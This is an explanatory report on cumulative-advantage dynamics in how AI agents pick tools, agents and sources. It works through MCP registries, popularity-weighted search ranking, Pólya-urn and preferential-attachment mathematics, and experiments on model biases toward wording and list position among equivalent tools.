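# Rich-get-richer dynamics in how AI agents choose tools, collaborators and sources

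## How AI agents come to rely on tools, other agents and sources

In a rich-get-richer process, each time an option is chosen, it becomes more likely to be chosen again. Sociologists and network scientists call this cumulative advantage and have used it to explain why a few scientific papers get most of the citations and a few websites get most of the links. AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf with little supervision, have begun to choose which online services to call, which other agents to give tasks to and which web pages to trust. If they favor options that are already popular, and their choices add to that popularity, much of the agent ecosystem could end up depending on a few services that became popular partly by luck. How plausible this is depends a good deal on how agents find tools.

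### Agents, tools and registries

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with memory components and access to external tools. A tool here is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, for example to search an online marketplace or make a bank transfer. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model is working from. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

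The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these exchanges a common format. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of Stein's paper for general readers, compares it to a universal plug. A developer has to wrap a calendar, database or weather service as an MCP server only once for any compatible agent to be able to use it.

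The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example using a weather tool. The host, which is the application the user has open, requests a list of tools from each connected server and merges the lists into one. One server's list includes a tool named weather_current, with a one-sentence description and a schema that formally defines its arguments (a location and, optionally, the units). To get the weather in San Francisco, the model calls weather_current with that city and imperial units, and the server returns a line of text reporting 68°F and partly cloudy skies. Under the protocol's specification, the model can decide when to make such a call, but a human should always be able to refuse it.

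The UK AI Security Institute found that the number of public MCP tools grew from around 5,000 to 177,000 in about a year. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. Nobody reads through a catalogue of 177,000 tools, so agents and developers need something to search it for them.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened an official tool registry in preview in September 2025. Maintainers publish information about their own servers there, and other organisations can build marketplaces or private company catalogues on top of it. The project's documentation says these catalogues can add data such as user ratings, download counts and security scans. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* page also mentions ratings and usage statistics. Marketplaces therefore add popularity data to the official entries,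 and they differ in how much of it they show.

Registries can list agents as well as tools. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and passes the parts to others. It searches an Amazon-hosted registry for help with a compliance check in employment law and gets back records of each agent's name, capabilities, evaluation scores and address. Agents find sources in much the same way. An agent researching a question queries a search engine or a scholarly database, receives a list of titles and snippets, opens a few and cites some of those.

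### One choice, step by step

Suppose a thousand agents need weather forecasts and can choose among five services that would answer any request equally well. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the tests of tool choice in *BiasBusters* from groups of five interchangeable services like these. Because the services in a group are equally good, if one receives half the calls, something other than quality has given it the lead.

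One of the thousand agents has to find out whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, and its host has access to several hundred tools. Putting every tool's description into the prompt would use many tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation describes a five-server setup whose tool definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. It also warns that Claude picks the right tool less reliably once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

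The agent therefore searches for tools first. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a query such as "weather", and the system compares it with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools on file. By default, it returns at most five matches. Other hosts build the shortlist differently. The Model Context Protocol guidance for developers also covers searches that compare meanings numerically, so that "forecast" can find "weather", and using a second, cheaper model to draw up the shortlist.

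The full descriptions of the shortlisted tools then enter the prompt. The model picks a tool based only on these few lines of text about each service and whatever it learned about them in training. It fills in the city and the date and makes the call.

The model can't choose a service that isn't on the shortlist, however good its description is. A shortlist of five can include every weather service if there are only five, but if there are fifty, it excludes forty-five before the model compares any.

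### Where popularity gets in

A popularity signal is any visible trace of earlier choices: a download count, a star count, a number of reviews, a citation count or a rank in a list. One place where it can enter is the ranking behind the shortlist. ClawHub, a registry of skills (packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do), had such a ranking in early 2026. According to a blog post by oolong-tea-2026, its search gave each skill a score for similarity of meaning, which ran from 0 to about 1, then a bonus for matching words in the name, and then a popularity term:

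0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

Because the score used the logarithm of downloads, a skill with 100 downloads gained 0.37 and one with 10,000 gained only 0.74. An exact match with the name added more than 1, so downloads alone would rarely lift an irrelevant skill to the top. But if two weather skills had these download counts and their texts matched the query equally well, the difference of 0.37 would decide which ranked higher. ClawHub has reportedly changed its search since.

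Salesforce's *How Does AgentExchange Search Work?* tells sellers on the company's agent marketplace that higher ratings contribute to better rankings. A rating records both that someone chose the product and how good they thought it was. Anthropic's tool search matches on text instead, but Anthropic also advises developers to keep their three to five most frequently used tools permanently in the prompt, where the model can call them without searching. Past use therefore guarantees that the model sees those tools, though only within that developer's application.

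Popularity counts can also appear in the text that the model reads when it chooses. A tool definition in plain MCP has fields for the name, description, inputs and a few other things, but none for downloads or stars, though a provider could mention its user numbers in the description. An agent that consults a marketplace can see such counts. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* presented skills.sh, a directory and leaderboard of skills, and skills.sh's *Documentation* explains that the leaderboard is based on recorded installs. A skill listed there, skills.sh's *Find Skills*, instructs an agent to check the leaderboard first, prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and be cautious with any that have fewer than 100. Claude Marketplaces lists the same instructions under Vercel's own account. In principle, this completes a feedback loop in which installs determine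 a skill's rank, the rank guides the agent's choice, and the agent offers to install the skill, which adds to its installs if the user agrees.

The remaining route is training data. A widely used weather service turns up in more tutorials, code and forum answers than an obscure one, so its name appears more often in the web text that models learn from. To test whether this exposure can cause favouritism, Blankenstein and colleagues train a model further on text saturated with one service's description. Training data can have this effect even if the prompt doesn't mention popularity and the host hides every count. A leaderboard can change by the hour, but a preference from training lasts until developers release a newer model or retrain the old one.

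### Reliance as a network, and how to measure it

Choices like these form a network in which every agent and every service is a node. An arrow runs from the chooser to the chosen, weighted by how often one calls the other. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) models agents that choose one another as collaborators in a similar way, with weights that record the tokens exchanged, the rounds of interaction and the reasoning effort. An agent in such a network can both send and receive arrows, while a weather service only receives them. A hub is a node on which a large part of the ecosystem depends. Failures spread in the opposite direction to the arrows. When service A goes down, the agents that call it lose their forecasts, and so may any agents that depend on those agents.

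A service's share is the number of calls it receives divided by the total number of calls. Suppose each of the thousand agents makes one call, and A receives 500 of them, B 200, C 150, D 100 and E 50. The shares are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 when they are all the same and comes close to 1 when one option out of very many takes everything. For n services with shares s₁ to sₙ that add up to 1,

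G = (1/n) × the sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs of services.

Five services make ten pairs. The differences in the four pairs that include A are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which add up to 1.50. The differences in the other six pairs add up to 0.50. Dividing the total of 2.00 by 5 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.325, and 1/0.325 is about 3.1. Reliance is therefore as concentrated as if the agents were split evenly among about three services.

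| Shares (per cent) | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 and five services with 0 | 0.70 | 3.1 |

The bottom row shows why both measures are worth keeping. Adding five unused services to the list raises the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.70 even though no agent changes its behaviour, while the effective number stays the same. A registry full of abandoned entries will therefore have a very high Gini coefficient almost regardless of what its active users do. Neither measure shows which service won, and both would be the same if A and E traded places, so evidence that luck determined the winner has to come from comparing several populations that started out alike.

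The arrows represent calls, which are also hard to measure because few providers publish them. Researchers use downloads or GitHub stars instead. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) uses stars, which are bookmarks that programmers give to projects they like. Stein points out that a download does not show whether any agent went on to call the tool.

### The argument in five premises

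The worry about popular tools can now take the form of an argument with five premises, each of which can fail separately.

1. Agents respond to popularity. Between two equally suitable services, an agent is more likely to pick the one with the stronger popularity signal. This is false if models go by the descriptions and disregard the counts, and it is idle if the counts never reach them.

2. Their choices feed back into popularity. An agent whose host installs a weather server once and which then calls it ten thousand times may add a single download to the public count. If the visible numbers mostly record what human developers install, agents can follow popularity without doing much to create it.

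3. The feedback is strong enough to concentrate reliance. A slight pull towards the leader might leave A to E with nearly equal shares indefinitely; the growth models of cumulative advantage make it possible to say how strong a pull has to be.

4. The winners are partly arbitrary. With interchangeable services this holds almost by construction, because no service deserves a lead. Real services differ in accuracy, price and uptime, and a popular one may be popular because it is good. In that case an agent that follows the crowd is using cheap and fairly sound evidence.

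5. Concentrated reliance makes failures worse. An outage at a service with half the calls does more damage than an outage at one with a twentieth, provided that the agents cannot switch. If they can move from A to B within a second, the harm is small. And a big provider may fail less often than a small one, since it can afford better engineers and more spare capacity.

Calls can also become concentrated without the feedback described in the first three premises. Suppose all thousand agents run on the same model, which happens to favour the wording of A's description. A then gets nearly every call, even though no agent has responded to popularity. The shares would look the same as after a long run of feedback, but hiding the download counts would not affect them, while a small edit to A's description might shift them a great deal.

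## Cumulative advantage: how popularity feeds on itself

How much a preference for popular services concentrates reliance depends on how steeply that preference rises with popularity. Below a threshold, leads gained by chance fade. At the threshold, the final shares are random, and above it, one service ends up with nearly all the use. Researchers built the models behind these results for plant species, citations and web pages, but the mathematics applies to any series of choices that follows the same rule.

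### From plant species to web links

The statistician Udny Yule worked out an early mathematical model of cumulative advantage in 1925 to explain why a few genera of flowering plants have very many species. A genus with more species has more that can split in two, so it gains new ones faster. In 1955 Herbert Simon applied similar mathematics to city sizes and other quantities with lopsided distributions.

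Famous scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described this pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that those who have will be given more, and those who don't will lose even what they have. Credit also affects which findings other scientists hear about, so the effect extends beyond prizes and reputations.

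Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a model of citations. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) describes a process in which success breeds success but, unlike in the Gospel verse, failure carries no penalty. A paper that nobody cites this year keeps the citations it had. If a paper's chance of being cited were strictly proportional to its past citations, a new paper with none could never get its first, so Price counted publication itself as one citation. A model of tool choice needs the same adjustment, so the examples below give every service one starting use.

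*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) applied the idea to growing networks, such as the web, and called it preferential attachment.

### The exponent alpha

For a fixed set of options, one number sets the strength of the feedback. If service i has had nᵢ uses so far, the chance that the next agent picks it is

nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … + n_N^α),

where N is the number of services. At α = 0 agents ignore popularity. At α = 1 a service with twice the uses is twice as likely to be the next choice, and at α = 2 it is four times as likely. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, treat this rule as one case in a broad class (they write β for the exponent).

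The five weather services from the earlier example, with 500, 200, 150, 100 and 50 uses, show why 1 is the threshold.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share so far (per cent) | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of the next use at α = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| at α = 0.5 | 34 | 21 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| at α = 1 | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| at α = 2 | 77 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, agents still favour A, but A gets only 34% of new uses while holding 50% of old ones, so its share falls. At α = 2, A gets 77% of new uses, so its share rises. At α = 1, A's expected share stays constant, and its actual share changes only by chance.

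α is hard to determine for real agents. Gottfried and Grosskinsky remark that one can barely measure the feedback function in a real system, so its shape is usually an assumption. But some cases are easy to work out. An agent that copies the choice of a randomly picked earlier agent has an α of exactly 1, even if it never sees a count, because it picks A with a probability equal to A's share.

The value of α depends on how agents choose from a ranked list as well as on the ranking formula, so the same formula can produce weak feedback or a monopoly. ClawHub's old search added 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads) to a skill's score. Suppose several skills match a query equally well. If an agent always takes the top result, the most downloaded skill gets every choice, a stronger advantage than any finite α would give it. If the agent chooses with some randomness, so that an extra 0.08 of score multiplies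 a skill's odds by about 2.7, the odds are proportional to downloads plus one and α is effectively 1. An agent half as sensitive to the score would have an α of 0.5.

### Below one: shares even out, slowly

When α is below 1 and the services are equally good, their shares approach equality over time, whatever counts they started with.

But shares can take a very long time to even out. For α between ½ and 1, results that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review imply that the gap between a service's share and an equal share shrinks in proportion to the number of choices raised to the power α − 1. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many choices at α = 0.75, and about a thousand times as many at α = 0.9. In this range, one service also eventually takes a permanent lead, although that lead becomes negligible as a fraction of all use. A registry with α = 0.9 could look much like one with α = 1 for as long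 as anyone used it.

### At one: the Pólya urn

The case α = 1 is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles at a random level. With this starting mix, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, calls the random limit the urn's remarkable property and notes that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of it.

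Drawing red first raises the chance of red on the second draw from ½ to ⅔, so the chance of two reds is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance of two blacks is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one of each, compared with ½ for two tosses of a fair coin. After any number of draws, every possible total of reds is equally likely, so a lopsided total is as likely as a balanced one.

For the weather services, the urn has five colours and one ball of each. Every way of dividing the calls among the five is then equally likely. The expected share of whichever service ends up in the lead is

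(1/5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.46.

The other four services have expected shares of about 26, 16, 9 and 4%, in order. Although all five services are identical, the leader typically has more than ten times the use of the last. The expected sum of squared shares is 1/3, which gives an effective number of three, and the expected Gini coefficient is 0.40. Luck alone would produce about as much concentration as in the made-up shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, which had an effective number of 3.1 and a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

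It would also produce a different leader in each run. Any given service has a one-in-sixteen chance of ending up with more than half of all use, and the chance that some service does so is five in sixteen.

Nearly all of this luck comes early. The standard deviation of a service's final share is 16 percentage points when each service starts with one use, but it would be less than 2 if each started with a hundred. Once a service has 500 of the first 1,000 uses, its final share will very probably be within about three points of 50%. Later agents still choose at random, but each choice is too small a part of the total to change the service's share much.

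The random limit is also sensitive to small changes in the rule for adding balls. In a variant that Pemantle describes, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. That one ball eventually brings the shares back to one half, which is the principle behind using random exploration as a remedy. But it would have no practical effect in this case, because halving the gap between the shares would require the number of balls to grow about 2⁵⁰⁰-fold. A true theorem about the limit can therefore be of little use for predicting shares in a real registry.

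### Above one: a single winner

When α is above 1, one service gets every use from some point on. The proof rests on a neat device. Give each service its own clock, which rings after a random waiting time that averages 1/n^α when the service has n uses, and let each ring add one use. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the clocks ring in an order with the same probabilities as the choices in the original model. Starting from one use, the average time a clock takes to ring infinitely often is

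1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + 1/4^α + …

At α = 1 this sum is infinite, so every service keeps getting uses forever. At α = 2 it is about 1.64, so a clock can ring infinitely often in a finite time. Once one clock has done so, the other services get no more uses.

A monopoly can form quickly. If the five services start with one use each and α = 2, the one the first agent picks has a 50% chance of being picked next. If it is picked again, its chance rises to 69%, and after a third pick in a row, to 80%. At α = 1, the same three chances would be 33%, 43% and 50%.

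Small leads also matter more than in the Pólya urn, even in a mature market. If two identical services have 610 and 590 uses, they would probably stay close to an even split at α = 1. At α = 2, a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote gives the first service about an 84% chance of taking the whole market. With 620 and 580 uses, the chance is about 98%.

The option that leads at a given moment may not be the one that eventually gains a monopoly. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) considers options with different feedback exponents. If the winner's feedback is much steeper than the loser's and the monopoly arrives late, the loser typically gets most of the early choices and then abruptly stops getting any.

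### When one service is better

Real services differ in quality. The usual way to include this is to multiply each term in the rule by a quality weight qᵢ, so the chance of choosing service i is proportional to qᵢ × nᵢ^α. Suppose A is 10% better than its four rivals, so its weight is 1.1 and theirs are each 1. An option's intrinsic appeal is the share it gets when choosers can't see what others chose. For A, that is 1.1/5.1, or 22%, of the calls.

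| Feedback strength | A's long-run share |
|---|---|
| α = 0 | 22% |
| α = 0.5 | 23% |
| α = 0.9 | 39% |
| α = 0.95 | 63% |
| α = 1 | approaches 100% |
| above 1 | approaches 100% or 0%, depending on early choices |

When α is below 1, the long-run shares are proportional to qᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 − α). The effect of luck fades, as it does among equal services, but differences in popularity end up larger than the differences in quality behind them. At α = 0.9, if A is 10% better than each rival, it gets about 2.6 times as much use as each of them. Use is concentrated on the best service, though perhaps more than its quality justifies.

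At α = 1 the best option's share approaches 100% from any starting point, as Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove for a class of feedback that includes the linear case. This is only limited reassurance for anyone worried about lucky winners, because the convergence is slow. In terms of the clocks, A's count grows like e^(1.1t) and a rival's like e^t, so their ratio grows like e^(0.1t). For that ratio to double, A's count has to grow by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048. If all five services start at 1,000 uses, A will have about two million before it has twice as many as each rival, and more than four billion by the time it accounts for half of all use.

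A bad start can keep a better service behind for a long time. Suppose two services start with one use each, and one is 10% better. After two million uses, the worse one is still ahead in about one run out of five. Self-correction, the movement of popularity back towards intrinsic appeal as choices accumulate, is therefore unreliable for differences of this size.

When α is above 1, the worse service can win permanently. In a large market the likely winner is the service with the highest value of qᵢ × nᵢ^(α−1), so a head start can make up for lower quality. At α = 2, a service needs just over 10% more uses to beat a rival that is 10% better. At α = 1.1, it needs about 2.6 times as many uses as the rival. Quality therefore matters most when feedback is close to linear, and less as feedback gets steeper. If feedback grows exponentially with use, quality no longer affects which service wins a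 large market.

### Lock-in

Economists call this outcome lock-in. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how an economy can get stuck with a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur's article with showing that the prevailing belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

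*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) presents an early version of Arthur's model, in which two equally common kinds of adopter arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. One kind naturally prefers the first technology and the other prefers the second. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, though the model has no exponent.

Suppose half of all agents value weather service A's format ten points more than B's, and the other half value B's ten points more than A's. Each past use adds one point to a service's value through bug fixes and better documentation. At first, each agent chooses its favourite, and because the next agent is equally likely to come from either group, the difference between the two services' use counts rises or falls at random. Once A is eleven uses ahead, its improvements outweigh the other group's preference for B. Every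 later agent then chooses A, and each choice widens the gap. On average, it takes 121 choices for one of the services to gain an eleven-use lead.

The losing service might have become the better one if it had been used as much. A small subsidy won't revive it, because the gap soon grows too large. This result depends on the improvements continuing. Arthur found that both technologies can survive if the improvements level off, as they plausibly would for something as simple as a weather lookup.

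In Arthur's model, the popular technology really is better for the next adopter, who is right to choose it. The harm, if any, is that the alternative never developed. But when tools are interchangeable, an agent can't tell from a high download count which will serve it better, and α describes only the agent's tendency to follow the count. Real ecosystems probably mix the two cases, since a widely used server also tends to get its bugs reported sooner.

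### Latecomers in a growing network

So far the set of options has been fixed. In the Barabási and Albert model, a new node arrives at every step and makes m links to existing nodes, choosing each with a probability proportional to the links it already has. After t steps there are about mt links, and each has two ends. A node with k links therefore gains k/(2t) more per step on average, and a node that arrived at step tᵢ has about

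k = m × √(t/tᵢ)

links at step t. By step one million, a node that arrived at step 100 has ten times as many links as one that arrived at step 10,000. Neither is better than the other, and the older one did not need unusual luck. In the Pólya urn all the options start together and early chance picks the leader, whereas here the date of arrival does much of the work.

Higher quality can make up for a late arrival, but the difference has to be large. If the node from step 10,000 were 10% more attractive than all the others, its number of links would grow as t to the power 0.55 instead of 0.5, and it would catch up with the node from step 100 at around step 10²⁴. If it were 50% more attractive, it would catch up at around step 100 million.

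The resulting distribution of links is a power law, in which the fraction of nodes with k links is proportional to 1/k³. About one node in a hundred has at least ten times the minimum number of links, and one in ten thousand has at least a hundred times. Barabási and Albert checked that the model needs both growth and preferential attachment. When new nodes linked to existing ones at random, very highly connected nodes almost disappeared. When they kept the preference but fixed the number of nodes, a power law appeared at first but broke down as every node became connected to every other. In their simulations, the power law also required α = 1. With weaker feedback the hubs are much smaller, and with stronger feedback a few hubs receive links from almost every other node.

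Growth also reduces the leaders' share of links. The node from step 100 still has far more links than most other nodes, but its share of all link ends falls from one in 20,000 at step one million to one in 200,000 at step 100 million. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, the leader's share settles at a fixed level. The registries that agents use have features of both models. The public catalogue of MCP tools keeps expanding, so it resembles a growing network in which early entrants have an advantage. But an agent that needs a forecast may be choosing from a short and fairly stable list within that catalogue, which is closer to an urn.

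### Telling feedback from a shared preference

Two hypothetical worlds have a thousand agents each. In the first, all the agents run on one model that favours service A, and they pick services A to E with probabilities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, regardless of what others have done. In the second, agents see five identical services and follow popularity with α = 1. The Gini coefficient of usage across the services averages about 0.40 in both worlds.

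The two worlds differ when each is rerun from the same starting point. In the first, A wins every time, and its share differs between two runs by about 2 percentage points on average. In the second, A wins one run in five, and its share differs by about 18 points. Arthur drew the same distinction more generally, calling a process ergodic if different sequences of small events lead to the same market outcome, and non-ergodic if the small events decide the outcome.

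Unpredictable winners are therefore good evidence of feedback, but a predictable winner is weaker evidence against it. If α is 0.9 and A is 10% better, A will win every sufficiently long run with about 39% of the use, compared with 22% without feedback. To detect this effect, an experimenter needs a second set of runs in which the agents can't see the counts. The Music Lab experiment used both parallel populations and a hidden-count condition with human listeners.

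Reruns can miss the role of luck when the choosers are language models. If a model learned to favour a service because that service appeared often in its training data, every rerun with that model will show the same winner. This result correctly indicates a shared preference. But the service may have become popular partly by luck before the model was trained, and reruns that start from the trained model cannot reveal that.

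Most real markets give us only one history to study. Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in the 1870s to stop the typing bars from jamming, and the petrol car, which by Arthur's account gained a small, temporary lead over steam between 1896 and 1898. These histories fit the lock-in model well, but we can't rerun them to see how often steam, for example, would have won.

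### What a heavy tail proves

Preferential attachment produces a power law, and many real networks have something like one. Researchers have often concluded from this alone that preferential attachment produced those networks. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that the mechanism and the pattern have become so closely connected that people often treat the pattern as evidence of the mechanism.

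A heavy tail is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because other processes can produce the same pattern. If a few tools are needed by nearly everyone and thousands by hardly anyone, independent choices will produce a heavy tail without any feedback. Barabási and Albert's basic model also fit only some of the data. It gives an exponent of 3, which matches Redner's earlier result for scientific citations, but they estimated exponents of about 2.1 for links between web pages, 2.3 for film actors and 4 for a power grid with fewer than 5,000 nodes. They had to suggest modifications to the model to account for these differences.

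More detailed data can help. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* points out that networks grown by preferential attachment differ from random networks with the same distribution of links, so their wider structure carries information that the tail doesn't. Researchers can also follow a network over time and measure how quickly nodes with many links gain new ones. According to *Evolution of networks*, a review by Dorogovtsev and Mendes, such measurements support preferential attachment in several growing networks, but the preference can arise indirectly. For example, a developer who copies the configuration file of a randomly chosen project will tend to pick up popular tools without looking at their popularity.

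Even in data collected over time, quality could explain why popular tools become more popular. A good tool gains users quickly and already has many because it is good, so past popularity would predict future popularity even if every agent ignored the download counts. An experimenter can test this by raising the download counts of randomly chosen tools without changing the tools themselves. If those tools then attract more agents than the rest, quality can't be the reason.

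## What makes a model pick one tool or product over an equivalent one

Several research groups have run small versions of this test by showing a model a few equivalent tools or products, changing one line in a listing and counting how often the model picks that item. Models choose very unevenly among equivalents, mostly because of wording and list order. Popularity also matters, but its effect depends on how it is presented. A seller's claim to have many users influences only some models, while a shop's review counts influenced all three models in the most detailed experiment, with an α between 0.4 and 0.8.

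### Uneven choices among interchangeable services

Blankenstein and colleagues took their services from RapidAPI, a commercial marketplace. They grouped services with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that could not do the group's task, and checked the results by hand. This left ten groups of five, for tasks such as weather forecasting and geocoding (turning an address into coordinates). For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five services could answer. Each model saw every request five times, and the researchers rotated the list so that each service came first once. Each model therefore made 500 choices per group in each of the experiment's three runs.

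They measured unevenness by the total variation distance from an equal split. For K services with shares s₁ to s_K,

δ = ½ × the sum of |sᵢ − 1/K| over all K services.

δ is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another service to make the shares equal. For the earlier shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, the distances from 20% are 30, 0, 5, 10 and 15 points, so δ is half their sum, or 0.30. If one of five services gets every choice, δ is 0.80. The same formula measures position bias when applied to places in the list.

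| Model | δ between services | δ between list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

These averages combine cases where a model had a clear favourite in a group, and list order made little difference, with cases where it had none and tended to take whatever was near the top. In geocoding, every model whose choices the researchers plotted concentrated on a single service, while choices among language-identification tools were much more even.

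Most of the models also tended to choose the same tools. The choices of GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen model correlated strongly, while those of GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a small model trained for tool use, were less similar to the rest. Agents running on models from several companies could therefore still send most of their calls to the same few services.

The researchers measured intrinsic appeal, which is very uneven even among services that can all do the job. They never displayed or varied a popularity count, so none of this shows that the models respond to popularity. Familiarity from training may explain some of the models' favourites, a possibility that Blankenstein and colleagues tested separately.

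### Wording and input fields

To see what the favourites had in common, the researchers described each of the 50 services by seven features. Two measured how closely its descriptions matched the requests. The other five were its age, the length of its name and description, its number of parameters, how readable its text was and how many promotional words it contained.

The match between request and description predicted choices best. When measured using the description of the specific function, it had a correlation with selection rate of 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. All seven features together explained between 14% and 39% of the variance, depending on the model. The low end of that range is about what seven meaningless features would explain by chance among 50 services. Older services, which have had longer to gain users, were chosen slightly less often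 than newer ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

Changing the text gave clearer results. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the listings with random characters and measured how far Gemini's and GPT-3.5's choices shifted, again as a total variation distance. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. For Gemini, scrambling all descriptions and parameter texts shifted the distribution by 0.45, and scrambling only the favourite's description shifted it by 0.42. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least chosen services produced a shift of 0.34. Scrambling names had smaller and more erratic effects.

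Swapping two services' descriptions reversed their shares in one group but barely mattered in another. Removing meaningful text moved both models' choices further from an equal split, so some of their preferences must rest on cues that the researchers did not identify.

A model reads a tool's input fields as well as its description. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied these fields, which are defined in the tool's schema, in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* Of the 367,174 MCP tools they collected, 169 were named send_email, and these used 78 different sets of parameters. In August and September 2026 they tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on tools that differed in only one respect. Renaming one email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of choices in a two-tool comparison to between 1 and 10%. When the field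 was named "receiver" instead, the tool kept 35 to 51%.

Li and colleagues changed the names and structure of tools' schema fields. Across five tasks, the typical change altered the odds of selection about 46-fold, compared with about fourfold for a change of server name. Parameters on their own mattered least in Blankenstein and colleagues' scrambling experiments, possibly because those experiments scrambled the text that explains each parameter rather than the names and structure of the fields.

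Some of these preferences have a plausible explanation. A field called "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, but the user had supplied an email address. When the user asked to send a copy to a second recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

### First in the list and first to answer

List order can decide which tool a model picks when the options are otherwise equivalent. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 mini and nano two identical listings and made them call one. Both picked the first about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory experiment with neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite preference, picking the first in only 21% of trials.

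Position bias matters for cumulative advantage because lists are often ordered by popularity. Suppose a registry lists two identical weather services in order of past use, and every agent picks the first 86% of the time. The leader then gets 86% of new calls, however small its lead. The service that gets the first call stays ahead permanently in about five runs out of six, and the eventual winner's share settles at 86%, even if no agent sees a download count. If the agents all preferred the second place, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, most new calls would go to the runner-up, and the two services would end up about equal.

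The advantage of being listed first shrinks when the options differ in substance. In Wang's experiments, order had no effect on GPT-5.4 nano when only one tool covered the region or language the user needed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the effect in money by raising the price of the first of two otherwise identical products until the model chose it only half the time. Being listed first was worth a price increase of at most 3.2% for models that were highly sensitive to price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Llama-3.1-8B kept choosing the first product even when it cost 80% more.

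Position effects can be larger in larger displays. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. Position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce them.

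When agents negotiate in a market, the order in which offers arrive can matter more than the order of the search results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents searched for restaurants or building contractors for customers, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. To test for bias, the study used three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally often from each position in the search results. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases. At its most balanced, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

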